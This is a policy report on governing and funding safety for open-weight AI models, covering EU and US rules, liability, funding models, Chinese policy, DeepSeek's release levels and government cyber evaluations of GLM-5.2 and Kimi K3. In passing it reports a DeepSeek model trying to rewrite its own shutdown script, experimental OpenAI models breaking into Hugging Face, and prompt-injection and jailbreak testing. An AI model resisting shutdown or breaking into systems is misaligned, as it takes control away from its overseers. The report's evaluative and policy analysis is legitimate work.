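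Schnurr also warns that suppliers who find the duty vague or excessive may refuse to serve high-risk users, and that the losses could be especially large in medicine. He wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, whose members include Microsoft and Apple, companies that would prefer lighter duties. His concern is still reasonable, because Alibaba earns nothing from the health line's download and could forbid medical use in its licence.

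The AI Office may publish model contract terms, which would make individual agreements easier to draft. For open models, publishing the information itself would be more efficient. If 1,000 medical adopters each spent 20 hours getting the same facts from Alibaba, they would spend 20,000 hours in total. Alibaba might need a few hundred hours to write one document for all of them. A private agreement also limits safety information to the parties who sign it, which makes the information a club good even when none of it is secret.

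The July amendments also spell out a duty to disclose "known limitations and failure modes". It applies when someone turns a finished, ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general office chatbot for triage. The original provider must also hand over technical documentation and allow testing. But it can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The duty to disclose probably wouldn't help the health line anyway, because Qwen's weights are a model, not a finished system.

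Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office if its developer breaks the rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to identify themselves and explain the alleged violation. The health line could complain if Alibaba failed to publish its training summary, but not if Alibaba failed to write documentation covered by the exemption.

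### Whether to regulate adopters directly

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford compare three ways to deal with risky modifications. Governments can regulate the people who modify models, make the original developers guard against modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

Direct rules for adopters would let a regulator act against someone who strips a model's safeguards. They would also make clear to well-meaning adopters what the law requires, and governments could use a simple registration duty to see who is modifying which models. Without direct rules, a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the training that the law forbids the parent company to do.

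The main argument against regulating adopters directly is that there are so many of them. Small companies would spend a larger share of their money on compliance than large ones, so some would close and others would ignore the rules. Regulators would struggle to check even a fraction of adopters. Many adopters also know too little about the original model to detect the dangers they create. For example, requiring the health line to keep Qwen's refusals intact would be pointless if the health line couldn't afford to test them.

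Putting the duty on developers keeps the number of regulated companies small. A developer of a closed model can vet the customers who fine-tune it, limit what they change and monitor the results. Williams and colleagues accept that many such measures are impractical for open models. Developers of open models must rely mostly on work before release, such as testing modified copies, leaving a margin for later improvements and warning adopters which changes are dangerous. Strict duties might also lead developers to forbid modification, which would remove much of the value of open models.

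Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and rules for developers, then regulating some adopters if serious harm continues. They admit that verified cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove the modification caused the harm. Direct rules would apply to an adopter only if the original model was already regulated and the adopter either knowingly weakened its safeguards or had other reason to believe the change created unacceptable risk. The adopter would then have to register and show that the modified model was still safe enough.

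This is a better test than computation alone, since it would catch someone who cheaply and deliberately strips the refusals from a very capable model. But it could discourage testing, because an adopter that finds weakened refusals in its model now knows about them and may have to register, while one that never checks can plead ignorance. A regulator could reduce this problem by protecting adopters that test, report what they find and repair it. Clear warnings from the developer would also help, because an adopter that received one could no longer claim it had no reason for concern.

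The Partnership on AI's 2024 guidance was an early, voluntary version of this division of labor. It gives each party in the chain tasks for preventing, detecting and responding to harm, based on what that party controls. A careful developer might follow it, but someone who uses a false name to upload models stripped of safeguards has no reason to.

### Liability after an accident

Liability law lets courts decide who should have prevented a particular accident, so lawmakers don't have to foresee every danger. Adopters who cause no harm pay for nothing but insurance. But a parent who sues because the health line gave a wrong dose would have to show that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, while the companies hold nearly all the evidence. Williams and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could presume the companies responsible in some cases unless they prove otherwise.

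The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, and EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A court can presume the defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for that product's defects.

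So the health line could be liable for a mistake that began in someone else's free model. It is less clear whether Alibaba could be liable too, because a free release that wins customers for its paid services might count as commercial. Alibaba would be the better party to pay for a fault in Qwen, but the parent will find the health line more easily, and that five-person company may not be able to compensate her. Fear of lawsuits could also discourage both companies from reporting faults to an exchange like SAFE.

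### American rules and proposals

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, and the states have tended to regulate very large developers and particular uses. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They have to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. The law has no exemption for open weights, but its thresholds exclude the health line and nearly everyone else on Hugging Face. A separate California law requires clinics to tell patients when AI wrote a medical message they receive, which a small clinic can easily do.

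Federal export controls have had a more sudden effect. In June 2026, Anthropic turned off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone because an order required a licence before any foreign person could use them, even inside the United States, and the company couldn't check every user's nationality (Khawam, 2026). In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam argues that export controls can still work for open models, but only at certain chokepoints. For instance, an order could stop an American company before it publishes a model, but it couldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing one.

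In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Several of these companies publish open weights, so the auditors could influence how the companies prepare a release. The accord doesn't cover adopters or the Chinese developers whose models many adopters use.

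The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Since the ban depends on a system's traits, publishing the weights would presumably be no defense. The magazine Reason argues that the bill would criminalize some AI that already exists. If that is right and an open model has one of the precursor traits, enforcers would have to deal with copies on ordinary people's computers.

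Most of these measures restrict what developers can do. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade instead. Leading laboratories would get the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The think tank wants American alternatives to Chinese models, which it says independent tests have found much easier to manipulate.

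The health line would gain a wider choice of models and could plan for replacements. But a fixed schedule could pressure evaluators to approve a model that needs more work, so the bargain would have to let them delay a release without penalty. The antitrust exemption would mainly help large laboratories share information with each other. Small adopters would benefit more if the laboratories had to publish the evaluations with the weights.

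### Effects on small adopters

The approaches differ in how much they ask of a company like the health line and how much they tell it about its model.

| Approach | Burden on the health line | Safety information it gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for ordinary open models | Almost none | Basic limitations and a training summary |
| EU high-risk rules | Heavy from late 2027, with some relief | Whatever it can get Alibaba to agree to |
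| Direct rules for risky modifications | None unless it changes a regulated model | Warnings from the original developer |
| Voluntary guidance | As much as it chooses to take on | Depends on the developer's goodwill |
| Liability | Little until an accident, then possibly ruinous | Mostly evidence from lawsuits |
| Export controls | Possible loss of a hosted model | None |
| Safe harbor for open releases | None | Evaluation results, if laboratories publish them |

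EU law exempts developers of ordinary open models from explaining those models to adopters. This is awkward for small adopters, who may still have to explain their own systems to regulators. Lawmakers could narrow the exemption so that large companies must publish the same explanation for their open models that they already have to give adopters of their closed ones. Volunteers and university groups could stay exempt, since the extra work might stop them from releasing anything. For a company the size of Alibaba, writing the document would be a small expense compared with training the model. Some developers might still decide that releasing a model for free in Europe wasn't worth the trouble, and European adopters would then lose access to the official version.

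## Paying for shared safety work

Suppose ten companies run health lines on Qwen, and each wants a test that checks its system's advice on children's medicine. The test would cost €10,000 to build and be worth €3,000 to each company. It would be worth €30,000 to all ten together, but a company that built it alone would pay €10,000 for a benefit of €3,000, so none of them builds it.

The ten companies could split the bill. If all ten pay 1, each comes out 2 ahead. But a company that keeps its money while the other nine pay comes out 3 ahead, because nobody can stop it from downloading the finished test. Four companies could pay 2.5 each and still gain 0.5, while three would have to pay 3.33 each and would lose money. So the project can go ahead even if six of the ten refuse to pay, and every company would prefer to be one of those six.

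In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson stated how much of a public good a group should pay for. A person buying a sandwich compares its price with her own benefit. But everyone can use the same test, so the group should add up all its members' benefits. It should keep improving the test until the next improvement is worth, to all of them together, exactly what it costs:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB is each member's marginal benefit, the value to that member of one more improvement, and MC is the marginal cost of making it. Suppose there are ten companies and every improvement to the test costs 10. The first version is worth 3 to each company, questions about newborns add 2, questions in a regional dialect add 1, and a nicer display adds 0.5. The companies should stop after the dialect questions, which are worth 10 to the group, because the display is worth only 5.

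Now suppose one of the ten has far more callers than the others and would gain 12 from the first version. It builds the test alone for a net gain of 2, and the other nine each gain 3 without contributing. But it won't add the newborn questions if they are worth only 8 to it, even if they are worth 26 to the whole group.

The large company also builds the test that suits it best. Suppose it can spend its 10 on an English test, worth 12 to it and 1 to each of the others, or on a multilingual test, worth 9 to it and 3 to each of the others. The multilingual test is worth 36 in total and the English one 21, but the company builds the English test because it would gain 2 on that and lose 1 on the multilingual one. The other nine could get it to build the multilingual test by contributing 4 between them, less than 0.5 each, but somebody would still have to collect the money.

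### What OpenSSL's failure revealed

Open-source software has had this problem for decades. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from web servers' memory. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* reported that 11 developers donated much of their time to OpenSSL and its foundation employed one developer full-time. The foundation had received $2,000 in donations the year before. ACM Queue estimated that $2,000 would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to work on more than half a million lines of code.

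Free riding explains only part of this. A large bank stood to lose far more from such a flaw than six programmers would have cost, so by the arithmetic above it should have hired them itself. But as MIT Technology Review noted, few people had heard of OpenSSL. Companies that didn't know they depended on it had no reason to pay for it, and those that did know could assume someone else was checking the code.

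A week after Heartbleed was disclosed, OpenSSL had received only about $9,000 in donations, mostly from individuals, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. The foundation's president wanted enough for half a dozen full-time employees. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected software that much of the internet relies on. According to OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed*, 19 companies committed almost $4 million, or about $210,000 each, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, among other things. OpenForum Europe thought it was too early to judge the results.

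An ACM Queue article criticized the practice of funding security only after a disaster. Waiting that long is harmful for any software, but OpenSSL's maintainers could at least release a fixed version that replaced the old one on most servers. Waiting is worse with open-weight models because faulty copies are much harder to replace.

Open-source software seems to be worth much more than people spend on it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* cites a study for the European Commission which found that EU companies invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018, with an economic impact of €65 billion to €95 billion. European companies also use code that Americans wrote, so some of that benefit may come from spending outside the EU. The figures are totals, whereas Samuelson's condition concerns the benefit of spending one more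 euro. Extra money may achieve little for a popular, well-staffed program but could prevent another flaw like Heartbleed in a neglected one.

### Seven ways to pay

| Way to pay | Who decides | What the money buys | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company consortium | Member companies | Tools and research that members want | Members neglect what only outsiders need |
| Philanthropy | A few grantmakers | Researchers and new organizations | A subject that they overlook gets nothing |
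| Public grants | Officials and expert advisers | Projects with an end date | Nobody pays for upkeep afterwards |
| Public provision | Ministers and legislators | A permanent staff | A new government has other priorities |
| Procurement | Government buyers | Products, and the safety evidence that comes with them | Buyers accept weak evidence or a worse product |
| Conditional pledges | Each contributor | Whatever the contributors agreed on | A few holdouts block the project |
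| Advance market commitment | Whoever writes the criteria | A finished model that meets them | Developers build for the test |

In practice, most of the large funds mix two or three of these.

### Company money

ROOST, the nonprofit that maintains free safety tools, is funded by companies and foundations. Its launch announcement in The Manila Times (2025) reported total funding of more than $27 million for the first four years, or about $7 million a year. The founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Discord's chief legal officer chairs the board.

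In July 2025, ROOST bought the technology of a startup called Cove, which sold a hosted service for reviewing harmful content. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) reports that ROOST staff spent several months rebuilding the product so that organizations could run it themselves, and released it for free as Coop in February 2026. Cove's investors had thus paid for much of the development of what became a public good.

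The messaging app Kyodo spends $260 a month to use Coop, even though the software is free. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes this as 60% less than the alternatives, which implies a saving of about $390 a month. If about 1,400 adopters each saved that much, their combined yearly savings would equal the amount ROOST raised per year, before counting any harm the software prevents. In its first two weeks at Kyodo, Coop caught 19 threats to child safety that ROOST believes would have gone unnoticed. These figures come from ROOST's own publicity about one satisfied customer, so the typical saving could be much smaller.

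Child safety matters a great deal to Discord and Roblox, which have many young users. ROOST offers less to a company that gives dosing advice than to a chat platform. At the end of its first year, ROOST (2025) acknowledged that some of the most urgently needed free components didn't exist yet, even for child safety.

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of more than $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in 2023 to pay for independent research. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, whose members build the models that grantees study, has managed the money itself since then.

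In December 2025, the fund announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects on automated red-teaming for biological risks, monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users, and tests of agents' hacking skills. No project title mentions small adopters or everyday mistakes. The projects won't help a nurse find out whether her system confuses pounds and kilograms, but they are reasonable priorities for companies worried about catastrophe, and everyone would benefit from progress on them.

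Thinking Machines, the developer of the Inkling models, funds safety research specifically on open-weight models. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for the company's fine-tuning service. Credits cost the company less than cash and bring researchers to its product, but researchers cannot use them to hire people.

### Philanthropy

The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving now spends far more than any of these company funds. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The amount expected for 2026 is about 150 times what ROOST raised per year.

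Coefficient Giving also decides quickly. A typical grant needs the approval of one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The AI Safety Fund, by contrast, announced its 11 grants about a year after asking for proposals. Speed is valuable in a fast-moving field, but it means the judgment of a few people shapes much of the research. Coefficient Giving names only a handful of its grants, and most of those support work on the most capable models.

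This money can support outside scrutiny. Redwood Research, for example, is getting more than $70 million over two years, and OpenAI brought it in to investigate after OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A research group that depended on OpenAI's grants would have found it harder to criticize the company.

Philanthropists can depend on the AI industry too. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and only part of the money would go to AI safety. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on the companies' value. If their shares collapsed, funding for outside checks could shrink just as the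 companies were cutting their own safety teams.

More money also doesn't immediately produce more experts. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint and that it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organization that pays well above nonprofit and academic salaries. Such salaries could attract people from the leading laboratories, but also from universities and small nonprofits, which would then have fewer people to maintain free tools.

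### Public money

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gives grants for research on making AI systems act as people intend. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round totals over £27 million for more than 60 projects, with grants from £50,000 to £1 million. The project's backers include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organization can make advanced AI safe and that it wants to support ideas from outside the leading laboratories.

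The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced in February 2026 that a second funding round would open that summer. According to the project's website, a similar program in 2026 is now unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A gap between rounds does more damage to a tool than to a researcher's work. If the grant for a guard model runs out, nobody updates the model while attackers keep finding ways around it.

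Governments can pay for the upkeep of open-source software. France's 2021 AI strategy included money for the core developers of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library with more than 3.5 billion downloads (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*). The government wanted to help small companies adopt AI and make France less dependent on foreign technology. Safety tools could qualify for similar support on the same grounds.

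A government can also employ the experts itself. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, who maintain Inspect, a free testing tool, and measure how well open models can hack. DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department, planned a budget for the institute of £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy about 6% less than the £60 million for 2026/27. Meanwhile, the institute will have more models to test, and each may need longer and more expensive tests.

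Tan and colleagues' proposal, which they call public AI, goes much further. They compare open models to a library whose books are free but whose catalog is so large that most visitors need to hire a guide. They therefore want governments to pay for running, adapting and maintaining models as well as training them. Publicly accountable institutions, such as universities and national laboratories, would host the models, and companies would make commitments on openness and safety. A government could also require developers to give auditors access as a condition of public funding.

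Under such a system, the health line might send its calls to a publicly funded host instead of running Qwen on its own server. The host could watch for rare failures across many small companies and fix the model for all of them at once, but it would also see their callers' medical questions.

Small versions of this exist. The nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility uses donated computing power from several countries to run models such as Switzerland's Apertus for free. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States lets researchers study the inner workings of open models without owning the hardware. Efforts to train models have had more mixed results. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that European projects split limited public resources among many small national models, and that the early models from OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, are unremarkable. But a sound-and-text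 model that the nonprofit LAION trained on public supercomputers had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026, more than twice as many as a popular Llama model.

Critics expect public AI to be slow, wasteful and easy for special interests to capture. Tan and colleagues answer with successes such as GPS, the internet and the European physics laboratory CERN. These examples show that public projects can work, but not how often, because the list leaves out failures. Tan and colleagues argue more convincingly that governments already spend a lot on AI and could attach conditions to that money.

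Procurement is the simplest way to pay for shared safety work. The Centre for Future Generations puts public purchasing in the EU at about €2 trillion a year. Most of that has nothing to do with AI, but even one ten-thousandth of it would be €200 million. The Centre wants public buyers choosing between equally capable products to prefer the one with a published safety evaluation. If a hospital bought software this way, a health line could read the evaluation for free. The Centre opposes a general rule in favor of open models, because closed ones will often be better and a bad public service would discredit the idea. Buyers would need enough expertise to recognize a poor evaluation, which a small town's purchasing office probably doesn't have.

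### Promises to pay later

A conditional pledge removes much of the temptation to free ride. Suppose each of the ten health lines promises to pay 1 for the dose test, but only if the other nine do too. A company that refuses saves 1 but loses a test worth 3, so it has a good reason to sign.

The drawback is that one company that doesn't reply can stop a project the other nine want. The organizers could require only eight pledges of 1.25 each, but then every company can hope to be one of the two that don't pay. Conditional pledges therefore work best in small groups whose members know each other, but the adopters of a popular open model are mostly strangers.

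Funders can also put conditions on the recipient. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed, while the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The condition protects Coefficient Giving from paying for researchers Resolution can't find. It doesn't solve the free-rider problem, since Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far.

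In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the US government to do this for safer open-weight models. The government would publish criteria for performance and safety and promise a fixed sum to American developers whose models meet them. Developers would get the money only on delivery, and the government would take no shares in their companies. Hedlin thinks the program would have to be worth tens of billions of dollars, partly because investors are reluctant to back companies that give their main product away.

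Taxpayers would pay nothing for failed attempts, but developers would want compensation for the risk of failure. Suppose a safer model costs $100 million to make and would earn $40 million from related services. A developer certain to meet the criteria needs a payment of at least $60 million. If it has only a 60% chance and would earn nothing after a failure, it needs about $127 million, because 0.6 × (127 + 40) is roughly 100. Small developers may also be unable to borrow the $100 million upfront.

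Writing the safety criteria would be harder than setting the price. A requirement that safeguards survive thousands of steps of hostile retraining would be worth paying for, but current tamper-resistant training falls far short in independent tests, so the government might wait years for a winner. With an easier requirement, the government would pay developers for models they were going to release anyway. An independent body would also have to keep part of the test secret. The government could hold back some of the payment until the developer had maintained the model for two years, which would give the developer a reason to keep it up after release.

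Hedlin's plan would pay only American developers, so it would give Alibaba no direct reason to make the next Qwen safer. The health line could still download the winning models.

### Whether companies would pay anyway

Some companies, like the large health line that gained 12, gain enough from shared safety work to pay for it themselves. NVIDIA sells more chips if people trust open models. Developers also have a reason to pay, because a well-publicized failure can drive away customers or lead to a successful lawsuit against them.

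Evidence from open-source software gives this argument some support. Haese and Peukert examined 13,740 open-source AI projects on GitHub and found that outsiders contributed more after a company joined, and that this increase lasted through the following year. The projects' owners also contributed more. After Microsoft adopted Google's Chromium software for its own browser, reports of security flaws and work on fixing them both rose sharply. The rise in reports was probably due to more people looking for flaws.

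But companies may prefer to join projects that are already growing, so some of the increase might have happened without them. The GitHub figures also count all contributions, including new features, which do nothing for safety unless someone tests them. And the study can't cover projects that no company joined. OpenSSL was nearly one of them, even though thousands of companies had a reason to care about it.

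Large companies are therefore most likely to fund work that benefits them directly, such as securing software they use. They are less likely to fund tests in languages with few paying customers, outside checks on their own models, or help with other developers' models.

### How funders steer the work

Funding can change research even when funders don't direct it. Smith and colleagues argue that a few large technology companies have disproportionate influence over which problems researchers and policymakers consider important. Widely used software such as PyTorch, which Meta created, also affects how other people build and test models. Their paper relies mainly on earlier scholarship and a workshop, so it makes this influence plausible but doesn't measure it.

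Sponsors can also change their minds. Haese and Peukert recall that in 2021 the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch changed its licence, which split the community and led others to build their own versions. A safety tool with one main sponsor runs the same risk. Adopters can copy the old code, but they also need someone to maintain it.

The subjects of the AI Safety Fund's grants may reflect its sponsors' preferences, or independent experts might have chosen the same ones. Outsiders could judge this better if funds published the subjects of the proposals they rejected. A fund could also give adopters seats on its board and let an independent body choose the grantees, as the Alignment Project partly does with its advisory board. One of that advisory board's seven members works at Google DeepMind, so it isn't wholly separate from the industry.

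None of these funds is an obvious funder for the ten health lines' dose test. The Alignment Project's smallest grant would cover the cost five times over, but a dose test isn't alignment research. ROOST concentrates on harmful content, and Coefficient Giving increasingly makes very large grants. A national health service might be the best candidate, because it pays for the hospital stay when a child gets the wrong dose and could easily save more than the test costs. But it would probably write the test in its own language and for its own dosing rules.

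## Cooperation between states

A government that wants safer open models depends partly on what other governments ask of their developers. Most of the leading open models come from China, people use them all over the world, and no government can recall a copy from a server in another country. If the United States banned its own companies from releasing open-weight models, a health line that runs on Qwen, a Chinese model, could keep using it.

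### What China asks of open models

China has detailed rules for online AI services, especially on censorship and monitoring, but it has been less strict about model files. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights but had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, then spoke about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness and security, although some observers took Xi's support for open source as approval for open releases whatever the risk.

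Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and customers for their cloud services. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end these releases, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organize people online in China. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to end them.

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, a standards body, gives the most detailed official advice. It published its first AI safety framework in 2024 and has revised it every year since. The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns that people can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models, because the developer alone designs their safeguards, outsiders struggle to audit them and users can't adjust them.

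The framework isn't binding. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. His interviewer adds that it sets out what people who download and use open models must not do. The framework may influence a company in Shanghai that worries about its regulator, but it will have little effect on someone who downloads the same model in another country.

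The committee also counts foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk. Mandarin generally uses the same word for safety and security, as Webster notes, so if an American official proposes talks on AI safety, the agenda may include American chip controls.

Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), pledged in December 2024 to pay for safety teams, test their models rigorously and be more open to outside oversight. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (Wang, 2025) describes a July 2025 version that added international cooperation and the risks of the most advanced models. But about eighteen months after the first pledge, the Future of Life Institute found no published tests of dangerous abilities for DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max.

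### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek became more specific on 3 December 2026, when it published a summary of its policy for managing large-scale risks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will now approve the online version of a model and the release of its weights separately. It will rate each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

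| Level | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard safety checks |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open model, but weaker than the leading closed ones | Protective measures, a test without outer filters, and approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | The committee's approval and evidence that the risk is safely below a red line |

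Rating each area separately is sensible, because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be the best available at hacking. But a model's level can change when other developers release models. Suppose the strongest open model scores 32 on a hacking test, the leading closed model scores 57, and DeepSeek's new model scores 45. If the score alone decided the level, the new model would be L2. If a rival then released an open model that scored 50, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval. A careless release in one country could therefore loosen the checks in another.

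DeepSeek will test every model without the filters that surround its online service. This matters for adopters because a company that runs a model on its own server has no filters unless it adds them. According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI recently found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them. Removing the filters is still a weaker test than the malicious retraining that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss.

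*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (Zhao, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's evaluators will assess what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. Assessing a model's inclinations is much less useful for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can change those inclinations.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams (Liu 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*). The committee can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits. It hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the most capable models, but it has promised to include with each future release a statement of the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing. Foreign governments can compare those statements with their own test results.

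### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

A government can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers. It used the compressed version that Z.ai appears to serve to customers, and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

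CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June 2026, with overall abilities similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it performed well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test it could not have seen in training.

The safeguards gave mixed results:

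- **Openly malicious requests.** CAISI made 30 requests for help with hacking that had a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used well-known tricks for getting around refusals.
- **Hacking without a stated motive.** CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 never refused.
- **Sensitive biology.** GLM-5.2 answered more questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.
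- **Hidden instructions.** CAISI hid commands in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model had to read. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded, although automated attacks designed for GLM-5.2 did better.

The comparison with American models is somewhat uneven because CAISI tested the American models' refusals with their developers' outer filters on, while GLM-5.2 had no such filters. It still fairly reflects what an adopter gets from each. The tests also measured only what people can get by prompting, without removing the model's refusals, so the results show the minimum misuse to expect.

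CAISI finished evaluating GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after the model became publicly available to download. Its findings could help adopters choose a model but couldn't affect the release. Governments were faster with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot offered the model online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

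The two main tests were ExploitBench and a 32-step simulated break-in. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far a model gets in turning each one into an attack. AISI also used the simulated break-in to measure how far open models trail closed ones.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
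| Flaws that gave full control of the target | Not listed | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the break-in | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

CAISI's earlier report put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, so small differences between models may not mean much. But the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models is too large to dismiss for that reason.

More worryingly, Kimi K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, and an attacker with the weights can keep running it. If each attempt had a 10% chance, ten more would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. One success in ten is a very rough estimate, though, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the testers had given the model access to it. The assessment is evidence that Kimi K3 can attack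 small, poorly protected networks, but not that it could break into a well-defended company.

The institutes' tests covered only hacking, and Moonshot's setup of the online version limited which tests they could run. The institutes still produced useful results within a week of the model's launch. If developers routinely gave evaluators a few weeks' access before publishing weights, governments could also test for biological risks while there was still time to change the release.

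### What rivals can share

Governments that compete over AI share some interests. Neither China nor the United States wants a terrorist group to use an open model to make a weapon. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers from Tsinghua University discussed such misuse with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in Munich in February 2026. The harder problem is cooperating on safety without helping a rival build more powerful systems.

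Hedlin compares sharing safeguards for open models to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. One such technology was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. In the 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about the idea without handing over their designs. Locks on Soviet bombs made Americans safer from a rogue officer or a thief without making the bombs more powerful. The designs were more sensitive because they could have revealed how American weapons worked or how to defeat their locks.

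Governments could divide AI safety information in a similar way.

| Kind of information | What to share | What to keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | How to run and score a test | Secret questions and answers about weapons |
| Incident warnings | What the model did, which versions are affected and how to limit the harm | Working attack code |
| Safeguard techniques | The training method and how well it held up | Dangerous training text, and findings that would also improve the model |

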